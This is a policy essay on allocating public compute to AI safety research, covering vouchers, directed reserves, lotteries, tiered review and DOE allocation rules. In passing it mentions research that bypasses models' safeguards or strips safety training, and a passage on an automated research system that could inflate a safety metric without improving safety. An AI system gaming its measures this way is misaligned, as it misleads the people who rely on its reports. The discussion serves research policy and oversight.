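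Somebody must also decide what counts as safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that runs a computing cluster for safety researchers, excludes work that makes AI systems more capable, even if they become safer as a result. Its *New Project Approval Form* defines capability broadly enough to include reasoning and accuracy on typical tasks, so a method that helps a model notice its own mistakes might be excluded because it would probably make the model better in general. A voucher office could ask for a one-paragraph description and reject only projects that clearly don't qualify, but it would still have to decide on borderline ones.

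A voucher in dollars gives its holder the most freedom, but it buys less when the price of compute rises. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a call from a US non-profit, reports that rental prices are rising and that access may become unreliable. If the price of a GPU hour doubled to $5, a $25,000 voucher would buy 5,000 hours instead of 10,000. A commenter on *Just Compute*, an online proposal for a charity that would buy chips for researchers, also notes that credits are just money set aside for computing, so they do not gain value when GPU hours do. The government could promise hours instead and bear the risk of price increases itself. But hours on different chips are not equivalent, and researchers who test closed models need money. Resetting the voucher's dollar value every year is probably the best compromise.

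**Approved providers.** Davies and Vipra objected that vouchers enrich the dominant cloud companies, but how far they do so depends on which providers are approved. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two US research groups, told the task force planning NAIRR that NAIRR would have to license its infrastructure from the large technology companies, which would entrench their power. They argued that these companies also shape the research itself, because they own the software environments in which researchers work. They preferred to spend the money on scholarships and on the study of AI's social effects. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, told FedScoop that NAIRR would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported that the institute was still sceptical after the pilot began.

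Ho and colleagues reply that a public supercomputer also needs chips and builders from concentrated industries, and that a research programme cannot replace competition law. But their own 2021 estimates support the critics' case. They found that Amazon's cloud could cost 7.5 times as much as a comparable government supercomputer in constant use, and 2.8 times as much if demand varied widely. Stanford HAI, which commissioned the blueprint, later argued that the programme should eventually rely more on public machines.

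A voucher scheme can answer much of this objection by also approving smaller cloud firms and public supercomputers. This does not help researchers who test closed models, because the voucher money would go to the company whose product they are testing, and that company could still close their account.

Vouchers might last 12 months, after which unspent credit returns to the fund. A single expiry date would cause a rush, and demand already peaks before the big AI conferences, so staggered dates would help spread demand. Some credit will go unspent because, as Ho and colleagues observe, cloud platforms are hard to use. The programme therefore also needs support staff.

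The other major objection is that small equal grants rule out large experiments. An experiment that needs 100,000 GPU hours would cost $250,000, or ten vouchers. Holders could pool theirs, and the government could let them transfer credit to one another but not sell it. Pooling would also show which experiments researchers have confidence in, because giving up their own hours for a colleague's experiment is stronger evidence of confidence than a five-star review, which requires no sacrifice. But everyone would prefer that somebody else gave up the hours, so pooling would support few large experiments.

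The $5 million held back could pay for 20 experiments of that size. XSEDE urged researchers to begin with a starter allocation, measure how well their code ran, and use the results to justify a larger request. Vouchers could serve as starter allocations in the same way. A panel would still have to compare proposals for the top-ups, so the scheme overcomes the objection only by giving up free choice for a quarter of its budget.

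Grant holders could publish a page on what they tried and what happened, including failures. This would take them an afternoon and provide the public results that Polanyi's mechanism depends on. The office would need to let them delay publishing dangerous findings, such as a new way to break a model's safeguards.

### When requests exceed the budget

Free compute attracts large requests. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI would take about 17 months to deliver that much with every chip running. The applicants were start-ups, which may want more compute than academics do, but a fixed voucher limits how much each person can request, not how many people apply.

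If 1,200 eligible people want the 600 vouchers, the office has to ration them, and every available rule involves a judgement about who should have compute.

| Rule | What happens to the 1,200 applicants | The judgement it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Everyone gets $12,500 | Who counts as a safety researcher, since each newcomer shrinks every share |
| Lottery | Half get $25,000 and half get nothing | How good an applicant must be to enter |
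| First come, first served | The fastest 600 get vouchers | Whether to favour groups with staff who watch for calls |
| Part payment | People who cannot pay their share drop out | Whether to favour groups that already have money |
| Newcomers first | Past users wait | Whether fresh ideas matter more than a proven record |
| Merit review | A panel picks 600 | Which research is most promising |

Setting a low threshold for entry to a lottery still requires judgement, but it takes far less knowledge than ranking 1,200 proposals and gives officials less room to favour a topic. Supporters of researcher choice therefore need to show only that a few broad rules, fixed in advance, do less harm than many detailed decisions, not that judgement can be removed altogether.

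### A shared pool in place of vouchers

Some recent proposals would drop individual credits and let safety researchers draw on a shared pool. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* suggests running it like a tool library. Funders would buy things too expensive or specialised for individuals to own, and members would borrow them, renew the loan or join a queue. Members would have to prove their skill before borrowing some tools. The post argues that grants reach only people who already look like researchers on paper, whereas open access could reveal who else can do the work.

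The library would have no committee picking projects, but somebody would still choose what to buy. The post acknowledges this but argues that one good purchase can serve thousands of users on projects the funder never imagined. That is a fair point about software or a specialised model, which many people can often share, but it is less convincing for GPUs because two people cannot use the same chip at full power at once. A pool open to everybody would also fill up with work unrelated to safety, so it would need at least a check on the type of project. The post proposes the library as a complement to grants, which would still fund well-defined projects.

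*Just Compute* proposes a charity that would keep more control. Researchers would apply for time on the charity's cluster, and donors could earmark gifts for their favourite fields, though a compulsory portion might go to whatever the charity considered most important. A commenter asked why researchers should prefer compute to cash, which they could spend on any cloud or on something they need more. The reply was that specialising makes a charity easier to run and to explain to donors. This is a good reason for the charity to offer only compute, but it does little to help a researcher who needs a salary.

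The Center for AI Safety's shared cluster has 256 chips, which could deliver about 2.2 million GPU hours a year. Members with an approved project face no limit on GPU hours. The center's *Compute Cluster* lists work as varied as an automated method for bypassing leading models' safeguards, a simple lie detector for language models, and a demonstration that an open model's safety training can be removed for a few hundred dollars.

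Even so, staff approve every project and review progress three times a year. The scheduling software puts jobs that need many chips lower in the queue, and no job may run longer than 48 hours without special permission. These rules keep the cluster available to many people but make large experiments harder to run.

Demand has also forced the centre to restrict access. The Center for AI Safety said in its now-closed form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that it served mainly professors because capacity was limited. According to its cluster page, the centre accepts new outside applications only from researchers who hold AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so applicants must first get past that funder's selection panel.

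## The case for directing compute to neglected areas

### Why researchers' choices can miss what the public needs

An academic with a compute voucher may know which experiment would do most for AI safety and still have good career reasons to run a different one. A doctoral student needs papers that a conference will accept within a few years. A junior lecturer needs results that a hiring committee will recognise, and improving on a method that other groups already use is a fairly safe way to get them. Someone who hopes to work at an AI company has reason to study whatever those companies hire for. Together, these choices favour work that helps researchers' careers, which may not be the work that would most reduce the risks of AI.

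Companies also influence academics by deciding which models to release. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) tracked papers on BERT models, which build on a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of these papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. That was still only about 3% of the conference's papers. BERT may have been popular simply because it was useful, but academics could examine its internals only because Google had released it.

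The cost of compute may also affect which subfields academics work in. Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million publications in 25 large subfields of machine learning. A 10% rise in compute-related words in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. This correlation doesn't establish what caused the fall. If academics left because they lacked compute, vouchers would help bring them back without anyone choosing their topics. The case for strategic allocation therefore depends on whether researchers would still have incentives to avoid neglected areas if compute were free.

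### Research that nobody can profit from

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the standard explanation of why markets underfund research. Suppose a firm finds a reliable test for deception in AI models. Other firms could use it at almost no extra cost, so society gains most if everyone has it free, but then the firm earns nothing from its work. If the firm tries to sell the test, buyers cannot judge its worth until they know how it works, and by then they no longer need to pay. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that firms would invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. He argued that a government or another body that does not seek profit would have to fund research.

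Richard Nelson made a related argument in 1959. In his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he still held that basic research makes many later inventions possible, and that nobody can predict which ones. This is a good reason for public funding, but Polanyi also used it to argue against steering science.

Arrow argued for public funding, not for letting the government pick topics. He even suggested that funders could contract with individual researchers if there were a way to rent the equipment they needed, which comes close to a compute grant. Supporters of strategic allocation add that the gap between what research is worth to the public and what it is worth to a company varies by topic. An AI company gains from research that stops its model insulting customers, and will probably pay for it. It gains much less from research showing that its tests for dangerous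 behaviour do not work, so public compute is more likely to produce research there that would not otherwise be done.

Besiroglu and colleagues base their policy advice on this gap. They accept that companies have good reasons to study safety where it makes a product more useful, but doubt these reasons are enough. Customers and regulators find AI risks hard to understand. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are spread across so many people that the company responsible suffers little of the harm itself. Releasing a product first may also be more profitable than testing it carefully.

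They therefore want public compute to support work that industry is likely to under-provide, and name four kinds:

- research that examines large models and explains how they work
- research on safety, security and robustness
- open models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases
- uncertain research with a large possible payoff, especially if it draws on several disciplines

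In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, Dakota Cary of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly asked the group planning NAIRR to support safety research and developers whom the market does not adequately serve. Cary wanted NAIRR to provide the compute through CloudBank, so the proposal combined public priorities with commercial cloud credits.

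These proposals do little to help a government choose among safety topics. Nearly all safety research falls within the first two kinds on Besiroglu and colleagues' list, so a government could follow their advice by reserving compute for safety and leaving every other choice to researchers. What industry under-provides also changes over time, and the paper's figures end in 2022. AI companies now do a good deal of safety research. Anthropic, for example, has used AI agents to search for ways to correct faults in small open models, such as a tendency to hide uncertainty. A topic that companies ignore is not necessarily neglected, because many academics may already be working on it.

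### Putting protective research first

Another argument for directing compute is that it could help protective technologies arrive sooner. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) praises broad efforts to give academics and non-profits compute, but says that targeted efforts may work better when the aim is to bring about particular technologies. The paper draws on differential technological development, the idea that society can reduce the risks of new technology by developing the protective parts of it sooner.

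The argument is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so the compute needed to build a system with a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Eventually many people will be able to build systems that only a few large companies can build today, and governments will not be able to supervise them all. Defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases need to be ready by then. Unlike most scientific results, a defence may be worth very little if it arrives two years late. A grant scheme that does not rank topics cannot put this urgent work first, although researchers may choose to do so themselves.

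Sastry and colleagues also want governments to supervise the compute they subsidise. They expect the overwhelming majority of academics and non-profits to use it well, but warn that poorly supervised grants in other sciences have paid for unjustifiably risky work. The warning applies to safety researchers who train models to deceive or look for ways around safeguards. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, advised NAIRR to require additional review for larger amounts of compute. A voucher office could adopt the same rule and still let researchers choose their topics.

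The argument about timing is theoretical, and Sastry and colleagues offer targeting as an option. They say they disagree among themselves about which of their paper's policies are desirable. They also point out that more compute helps only if skilled people are available to use it, and that many economists prefer giving cash to giving goods.

### Why competing researchers crowd together

In Arrow's account, firms invest too little in research because other people get much of the benefit. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) found a bias in the direction of research that would remain even if researchers received the full value of their discoveries.

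Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the popular problem is worth 150 and the other 100, and that a researcher working alone on either has a 50% chance of solving it. If both work separately on the same problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, and each is equally likely to get the reward.

If the two researchers take one problem each, the expected value of their work is 75 plus 50, or 125. If both take the popular problem, it is 75% of 150, or 112.5, so society does better when they split up. But the researcher on the less popular problem expects a reward of 50, and would expect 56.25 (half of 112.5) after switching. Only 37.5 of that is added value from work on the popular problem. The other 18.75 comes out of the first researcher's expected reward. So the second researcher switches, and the less valuable problem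 gets no attention.

The losses grow when researchers can move from one problem to the next. Everyone who loses a race has to start again elsewhere, which takes time and money. Researchers also rush to solve the best problems before competitors do, which leaves a poorer set for later. In rough calculations, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that an ideal allocation was worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one when researchers could not move. When they could move, and problems varied in value roughly as patents do, competition achieved only about 28% of the ideal value. These figures illustrate what could happen in patent races, and academic safety researchers who share their findings would probably lose less.

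Hopenhayn and Squintani think academic careers could worsen the bias by drawing people towards a few prominent breakthroughs. They suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research, as governments have done for drugs against rare diseases. They also have an answer to Hayek. Economists often favour tax breaks for research because these leave the choice of topic to the well-informed people who do the work, but in this model those people's choices cause the problem.

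However, the model assumes away Hayek's objection, because everyone in it knows what each problem is worth before starting. It shows what a well-informed funder could gain, but not whether real funders know enough. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, model firms that race to make easy discoveries of lower value. In their model, a policy can correct this only if it accounts for discoveries that firms could have made but did not. Prizes and patents may fail because they reward only what somebody has found. A funder who directs compute can consider the missing discoveries, but has to estimate their value.

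*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post from the US philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports that many critical gaps in AI safety had attracted no good applications. The organisation closed a call for proposals and put more effort into finding people to start the missing projects. However, its own staff judged what counted as a gap, and some of the examples, such as a scorecard for AI companies, need little compute. The new approach also takes far more staff time per dollar awarded, as it would for a government.

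### A model with two areas

A simple model shows how much value might be lost to crowding and when trying to correct it would do harm. In the model, a government has 100 units of compute to divide between a popular area of safety research, A, and a neglected one, B. The value of research in each area is the square root of the compute it uses, so four times as much compute produces twice as much value. The square root represents diminishing returns, since researchers usually learn more from early experiments in an area than from later ones.

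Under a voucher scheme, 100 researchers receive one unit each, and 90 of them work in area A. Under strategic allocation, the government gives each area 50 units.

| Case | Compute used in A | Compute used in B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | 90 | 10 | 9.49 + 3.16 = 12.65 |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14 |
| Equal split, but B can use only 20 units | 50 | 20 | 7.07 + 4.47 = 11.54 |

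The equal split is worth about 12% more than the vouchers, a moderate gain considering how lopsided the voucher allocation is. Starting from that allocation, moving one unit of compute from A, the crowded area, to B loses about 0.05 of value in A and gains about 0.15 in B. If choosing the split used up a fifth of the compute, through delays for example, the remaining 80 units divided equally would produce 12.65, the same as the vouchers.

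Perhaps few people work in B because research there achieves less. Let *w* be the value of research in B relative to research in A that uses the same amount of compute, so that *w* = 0.5 means half as much value. The vouchers then produce 9.49 + 3.16*w*, and the equal split produces 7.07 + 7.07*w*. The equal split produces more only when *w* is above about 0.62, so a funder who prefers it has to believe that B is nearly two-thirds as productive as A. If *w* is lower, a smaller shift of compute toward B might still help.

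In the last row of the table, research in B is just as productive as in A, but B has too few people or suitable experiments to use more than 20 of its 50 units, so 30 go unused. The total falls to 11.54, which is worse than the vouchers even though the government was right that B deserved more. The equal split beats the vouchers only if B uses at least 32 units. Before directing compute to a small field, a funder needs to find out how much the field can use.

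The model does not explain why 90 people chose A. If the researchers in each area shared its value equally, each person in A would get about 0.11 and each person in B about 0.32, so people would move to B until the rewards were equal. Hopenhayn and Squintani likewise find that, when researchers cannot move between problems, competition causes no bias if returns follow a square root. Something else must keep people in A. It could be the job market or the years it takes to learn the methods used in B, and in those cases directing compute to B would help. But researchers may also avoid B because they know that *w* is low, and we cannot tell from the 90 to 10 split which explanation is right.

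It also leaves out any benefit that findings in one area bring to the other. If B next needs the methods developed in A, the vouchers are worth more than 12.65. Capability spillover could change the result in either direction, depending on which area has more of it.

### Experiments with a minimum size

Under a square-root rule, the first unit of compute is the most valuable, but some experiments yield nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose a team needs a million GPU hours to test whether a method that removes deceptive behaviour from small models also works on a large one. Dividing those hours into a hundred awards of 10,000 would support a hundred small experiments but leave the question unanswered. To answer it, the funder has to give one team the full million hours and turn down the other 99.

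Academics have rarely worked at the largest scale. In Besiroglu and colleagues' data, the largest model of its type from an academically led team used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model, even though the team had supercomputers at a US national laboratory. Sastry and colleagues compare AI with particle physics, in which countries share the cost of equipment that no university could afford. One version of this idea is an international "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European physics laboratory. Sastry and colleagues also give the counterargument that several separate efforts might make faster progress than a single large one.

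This is mainly an argument for making some large awards, which a funder could choose by open competition without favouring any topic. It also supports directing compute to a neglected area when that area is small. Researchers in a popular area might pool enough vouchers for a large experiment, but those in a field of five could not, even if they all agreed. Large awards also have to cover engineers' salaries, because running a job across a large cluster is a specialised skill and most doctoral research is done by individuals or small teams.

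The bigger the experiment, the more a funder has to decide before seeing any results. The economist Charles Hitch described this problem in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps invited companies to build prototype aircraft at their own expense, tested them, and bought the best. Once a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, the Air Force had to choose from drawings. It tended to favour the most optimistic proposal and usually had no competing design to turn to afterwards.

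### Grants of $100 million

In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2026) of the safety organisation Apollo Research tries to avoid this trap at a very large scale by proposing that funders pay for safety research done mostly by AI systems. He thinks that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that safety funders have spent too little and too cautiously. Existing organisations can grow only so fast, but automated research could use much more compute almost immediately.

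A grant would grow in stages:

1. The team receives about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for compute. It must show that a measure of safety improves as the team spends more, and team and funder agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough.
2. If the evidence is convincing, the team receives $14 million, of which $10 million pays for scaling up the research. It then has to show that returns are not falling off much.
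3. If returns hold up, the team receives $108 million, of which $100 million goes on scaling up further. This could follow the previous stage within a few months.
4. The team publishes enough for others to benefit and works with AI companies to put the methods into use.

At $2.50 per GPU hour, $100 million would buy 40 million hours, enough to run every chip in Isambard-AI for about ten months. Much of the money would probably go to access to closed models instead. Hobbhahn addresses funders in general, but a public scheme would need to be able to make follow-up awards quickly, which a yearly call does not allow.

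The proposal's most obvious weakness is its measure of safety. If a team counts the distinct signs of bad intentions that its automated system finds inside a model, for example, the system could learn to raise the count without making any model safer. Hobbhahn accepts this risk and says that a funder should end a programme if its measures keep failing this way. Anthropic guards against the problem in its own automated research by holding back some tests. Its agents try to improve their scores on the other tests, and researchers can then check whether the improvement carries over to the held-back ones. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) raises a deeper doubt. It argues that structural barriers hold alignment research back, and challenges the belief that the work will speed up as AI systems become more capable.

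A staged grant may also favour topics that are easy to measure over topics that are neglected. Hobbhahn considers monitoring AI systems one of the most obvious candidates for automation, because almost any part of it can be scored. Conceptual research, which asks what a safe system would look like, would be the most valuable to automate, but Hobbhahn is much less sure how to do it and warns that progress there could also make AI more capable. A commenter on Hobbhahn's proposal asked what an independent group could do that a team inside an AI company could not, since the company has better models and more compute. One answer, from Besiroglu and colleagues, is that outsiders are freer to publish results a company would dislike.

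### Political capture and fashion

Opponents say that a government with the power to direct compute will use that power for political ends, and recent British policy gives them some evidence. In June 2026 Sovereign AI doubled the AIRR compute available to the start-ups it supports. Computer Weekly reported that the first six recipients included companies working on AI models for biology, and quoted the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, on the need to support "strategic national champions". Directing compute towards economic growth in this way can leave neglected research no better off.

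Supporters of directed safety compute can reply that ministers will set priorities anyway, and that these may leave out safety, as the 2026 open access call did. If safety researchers refuse on principle to ask for a directed share, the compute may go to other priorities. This reply is strong where a government already directs most of its compute. It is weaker where a government still leaves the choice to researchers, because a directed safety programme could create powers that a later minister uses for something else.

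Experts can also capture a programme, because the people who know most about a neglected topic usually work on it and would gain from more funding. Hobbhahn, for instance, openly states that Apollo Research is building a product around its monitoring research. He may still be right about monitoring, but a public funder should have people with no stake in a topic judge whether it deserves priority.

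Fashion may be harder to guard against, because nobody has to act in bad faith. Officials read the same papers and meet the same people as researchers do. A proposal on the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page would have two US government bodies highlight critical areas of research on AI assurance and security. The areas that most experts call critical may well already attract the most people. If a funder in the two-area model moved five of B's ten units to A, the total would fall from 12.65 without any direction to 11.98.

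Some of these risks depend on how a government designs its programme. Arrow cites Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky research and to centralise too much, though Hitch thought better policies could correct the centralisation. Arrow's own advice was to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in. For compute grants, this would mean modest, fixed-term awards in several neglected areas. The funder could also require evidence that an area is short of compute as well as important, since a topic's importance is often the reason many researchers already work on it.

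## The case for a mixed scheme

A mixed scheme gives small amounts of compute to almost any eligible researcher for exploratory work. The funder directs larger amounts to big experiments and to areas that attract few applicants.

A mixed scheme uses different rules for different tasks, whereas a simple compromise would score every application partly on merit and partly on fit with the funder's priorities, as Gateway assessors do in the UK. The rules should differ mainly because a review costs about the same however large the grant is. Suppose a careful review takes 20 hours of experts' time at $100 an hour, or $2,000. At $2.50 per GPU hour, that is 8% of the value of a 10,000-hour award but less than 0.1% of a million-hour one. A bad million-hour award also wastes as much compute as a hundred failed 10,000-hour ones, any of which might have turned up something no panel would have chosen to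 pursue.

### A US scheme with three tracks

The US Department of Energy has run a mixed scheme on its largest supercomputers for over a decade. INCITE (2024), the biggest of its three programmes, sets out the division:

| Programme | Share of computing time | How it chooses projects |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Open competition, judged by outside scientists |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | 30% | Peer review, for work that fits the department's mission |
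| Director's Discretionary | Up to 10% | Rolling decisions by each centre's managers |

INCITE, the open programme, makes very large grants. It expects most awards on its two fastest machines to be between 500,000 and 2 million node hours (a node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer). Researchers from any country can apply, and they need no funding from the department, but only a quarter to a third of new proposals succeed. Funders can therefore support large experiments without choosing the topic, which weakens the simplest version of the mixed view.

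The open share has been stable. White's *INCITE Overview* (2012) described the same 60/30/10 division, and OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) still offers up to 60%. The directed share has varied more. By 2021, ALCC received 20% of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and up to 10% went to a project preparing software for the next machine (OLCF, 2021). In 2020, ALCC provided 2.3 million node hours for COVID-19 research, equal to more than a third of the time it used on Summit that year. For 2026–27, DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* gives ALCC's share as a range of 10% to 30% of each machine.

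ALCC was working as intended, since responding to emergencies is one of its purposes. But a safety reserve inside a directed track could shrink whenever something more urgent came up. A government could publish the safety share separately and take emergency hours proportionally from every track.

The split is very different at NERSC, another of the department's computing centres, where programme managers award 80% of the time to research within the department's mission, according to its *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. The right split depends on what a machine is for, so officials need clear aims to choose one for a mixed scheme. If officials have not decided whether a safety reserve should produce results quickly or build up a small field, they cannot tell whether a year with few papers and ten new researchers was a success.

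### How much to reserve

In the two-area model, an equal split did worse than vouchers when the neglected area, B, could use only 20 of its 50 units. If the other 30 units return to the popular area, A, it uses 80 units and the total value is 8.94 + 4.47 = 13.42. That is more than the 11.54 produced when the 30 units go unused and the 12.65 produced by vouchers, but less than the 14.14 that an equal split would produce if B could use all 50 of its units.

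A funder that knew B's limit could have reserved 20 units from the start and got the same 13.42. Returning unused hours protects a funder that guesses too high, but only if the hours come back in time for A to use them. A has to use at least 17 of the 30 returned units for the total to beat the vouchers. Starting with a reserve slightly above an area's recent use, and enlarging it when good applications exceed the supply, is therefore safer.

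Economists have studied a similar problem in school admissions. *Effective affirmative action in school choice* (Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim, 2013) compared a strict cap on majority students with a reserve for minority students that lets others take unused places. Under a standard admissions method, the reserve left some students better off than the cap did and none worse off. In some simulations, strict caps made up to 25% of minority students worse off, because majority students who were kept out of schools with empty places competed for places elsewhere. Similarly, if other teams could not use idle compute reserved for safety, they would compete for general compute, where safety researchers also apply.

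A formal reserve can also change almost nothing. Boston gave local children priority for half the places at each school, yet *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) found that only 3% of applicants at a main elementary entry point would have got a different result without local priority. This happened because of the order in which the city filled places. Filling the open places first would have produced nearly three-quarters of the largest effect that local priority could have. The city abolished the priority once it understood this.

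A compute funder could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it has ten equal awards and reserves four for safety, and that four of the ten best proposals are safety projects. If it fills the reserve first, those four take the reserved awards and the other six take the open ones, so the same ten proposals win as would have won without a reserve. If it fills the open awards first and two go to safety projects, the reserve supports four more, for a total of six.

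Applicants may also choose between tracks strategically. India reserves 27% of places at its public technical colleges for one category of disadvantaged applicants, and unfilled places revert to general admission. Aygün and Turhan (2021), in *How to De-reserve Reserves*, show that under the procedure adopted in 2015, some applicants could do better by hiding that they qualified for a reserved place, and propose a method that removes this incentive. A compute funder could use one application form for both tracks and consider every eligible safety project for open awards before reserved ones, so that nobody has to guess which track is easier.

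### When unused hours return

Many projects use their compute more slowly than they planned. On 1 July 2024, only 36% of projects at NERSC were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial GPU award by the end of the year, while 14% had already used that much. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, the centre takes time back from slow projects during the year and gives it to programme managers, who redistribute it as they see fit. In a mixed scheme, this time could go to the common pool instead.

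ALCC cuts underused awards on fixed dates and by fixed percentages, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. On 1 November 2026, four months into the programme's year, a project that had used less than 10% of its award lost a quarter of the unused balance. On 1 March 2027, a project that has used less than 25% will lose half. A team with 100,000 hours that had used only 5,000 by November would have lost 23,750. If it had used 15,000 in total by March, it would lose another 30,625 and have 30,625 left.

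Rules that take back unused hours suit steady work better than safety experiments that begin with months of small tests and end with one large training run. They may also tempt teams to run pointless jobs before a deadline. ALCC reminds project leaders two weeks before a reduction and lets them request an exemption. The managers of a safety reserve could also ask each team for a planned schedule and take back hours only when the team fell behind it.

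### Vouchers worth more in priority areas

A funder could also encourage work in neglected areas by making vouchers worth more there. Researchers would still choose their own topics, with more freedom than under a guided voucher, whose holder chooses with an adviser's help. Hayek's argument depends on price signals, which research lacks, and the bonus would act as one.

Suppose that, in the two-area model, each researcher in B receives 50% more compute than each researcher in A, with total compute still at 100 units. If nobody changes field, B's share rises from 10 units to 14.3 and the total value rises from 12.65 to 13.04. If ten people move from A to B, the total value reaches 13.75. Researchers in A who relabelled their work as B to claim the bonus would reduce the gain, but even if all of them did so, the total value would only fall back to 12.65, less the cost of checking claims.

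A bonus also requires less confidence in the funder's judgement. Even if no researchers move to B, the 50% bonus beats plain vouchers when research in B is more than 37% as productive as research in A. For the equal split, the threshold is 62%. But a bonus would do little for an area that lacks trained people, and it could not support a million-hour experiment.

### Revising priorities and moving up

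Priorities that last for years may outlive the problem they were meant to solve, but frequent changes, like those between the UK's first calls, discourage people from entering a field. A list of priorities can also grow too long to show which problems matter most. The US Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI, announced 26 challenges in February 2026 and later expanded the list to 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). A funder could review its safety priorities every year, drop any that nobody can still justify, and honour existing awards until they end.

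Small grants can prepare people for large ones. INCITE encourages applicants to request discretionary time first, so they can adapt their code and measure how well it runs. If a promising proposal is not technically ready, reviewers can suggest a preliminary award instead of rejecting it. INCITE also sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have not led an INCITE project. The directed Genesis Mission has also started small, with most of its first 278 awards going to small teams and more second-phase awards to follow, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*.

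A safety researcher in the UK can start with a Gateway award but has no obvious next step. A mixed scheme could let Gateway users apply for 50,000 or 100,000 hours in the same subject. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the larger experiment was worth doing, since code that runs well may address a trivial question.

### A share chosen partly by lot

Small open grants add variety only if the funder supports unfamiliar ideas. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2019) uses computer simulations to test how different funding rules affect this. Each possible project is a point on a map, with similar projects close together. The height of a point represents the importance of what the project would find. Scientists hold grants for two to seven years. When a grant ends, its holder tries to move to the highest neighbouring point and competes for a new grant against newcomers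 placed at random on the map.

Avin compared several ways of choosing among them over 50 simulated years:

- an ideal funder picks the projects with the highest true value
- peer review picks the best of the projects it can assess, which are those within two steps of past work
- a lottery ignores merit
- a closed system funds only the original scientists
- a half-lottery awards half the grants by peer review and half by lot among projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to assess

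Completing a project uses up its value. In the fuller simulations, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and opens a new area elsewhere on the map.

On large maps, the lottery did much better than peer review. Peer review kept funding work near earlier successes, where the best results had already been found, while the lottery funded work in unexplored areas. In the fuller simulations, the lottery and the half-lottery did about as well as the ideal funder. When Avin let reviewers assess projects four or five steps away, the half-lottery still did slightly better than peer review.

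In the simulations, the choice of rule mattered much less on maps with fewer than about 10,000 possible projects. AI safety as a whole probably has more than that, but a single narrow topic may not. The simulations also favour lotteries by scattering newcomers at random. Real applicants share teachers and follow the same fashions, so a lottery among them would produce less variety. All the simulated scientists are equally skilled. Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model.

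*Science Utopia?* (2026), which uses language models to simulate a research community, gives another reason for caution. Simulated communities with many bold explorers covered more topics at first, but more researchers eventually dropped out and the range of topics narrowed. Communities that explored cautiously kept their variety for longer. If real careers work this way, people who win grants for unusual projects by lottery will need a route to further support.

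Some funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, already use lotteries to encourage new ideas (Avin, 2018, *Mavericks and Lotteries*). The draw in the UK's open access call does little to widen the range of topics, because reviewers have already scored every proposal on its fit with official priorities. A mixed scheme closer to Avin's half-lottery would set aside some open hours for technically sound proposals unlike any it had funded before, and draw lots among them.

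### Stricter review for larger grants

Risk is a separate reason to treat small and large grants differently. GovAI's *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) proposed that NAIRR use tiered access, with stricter safeguards for projects that receive more compute. Someone with a small grant might only have to describe the planned work and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. A project with a large grant could face a longer review, rules about publishing its model, and outside testers who try to make the model misbehave. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, also recommended that the British government use tiered access.

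Heim and Anderljung use compute as a rough measure of risk because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more good or harm. A project's stated purpose is a less reliable guide, since a system built to discover drugs might also be used to design poisons. They suggest setting thresholds as a fraction of the compute used to train the leading models, with different levels for different fields. Leading protein-folding models, for example, need much less compute than leading language models.

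These checks screen for danger, so a funder could apply them without ranking research topics. They fit safety research imperfectly, because some of its riskiest work, such as removing an open model's safety training, needs little compute. A safety programme would therefore need to ask even applicants for the smallest grants whether they planned to attack a model's safeguards, and refer those who did for closer review.

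## Whether compute is what safety researchers lack

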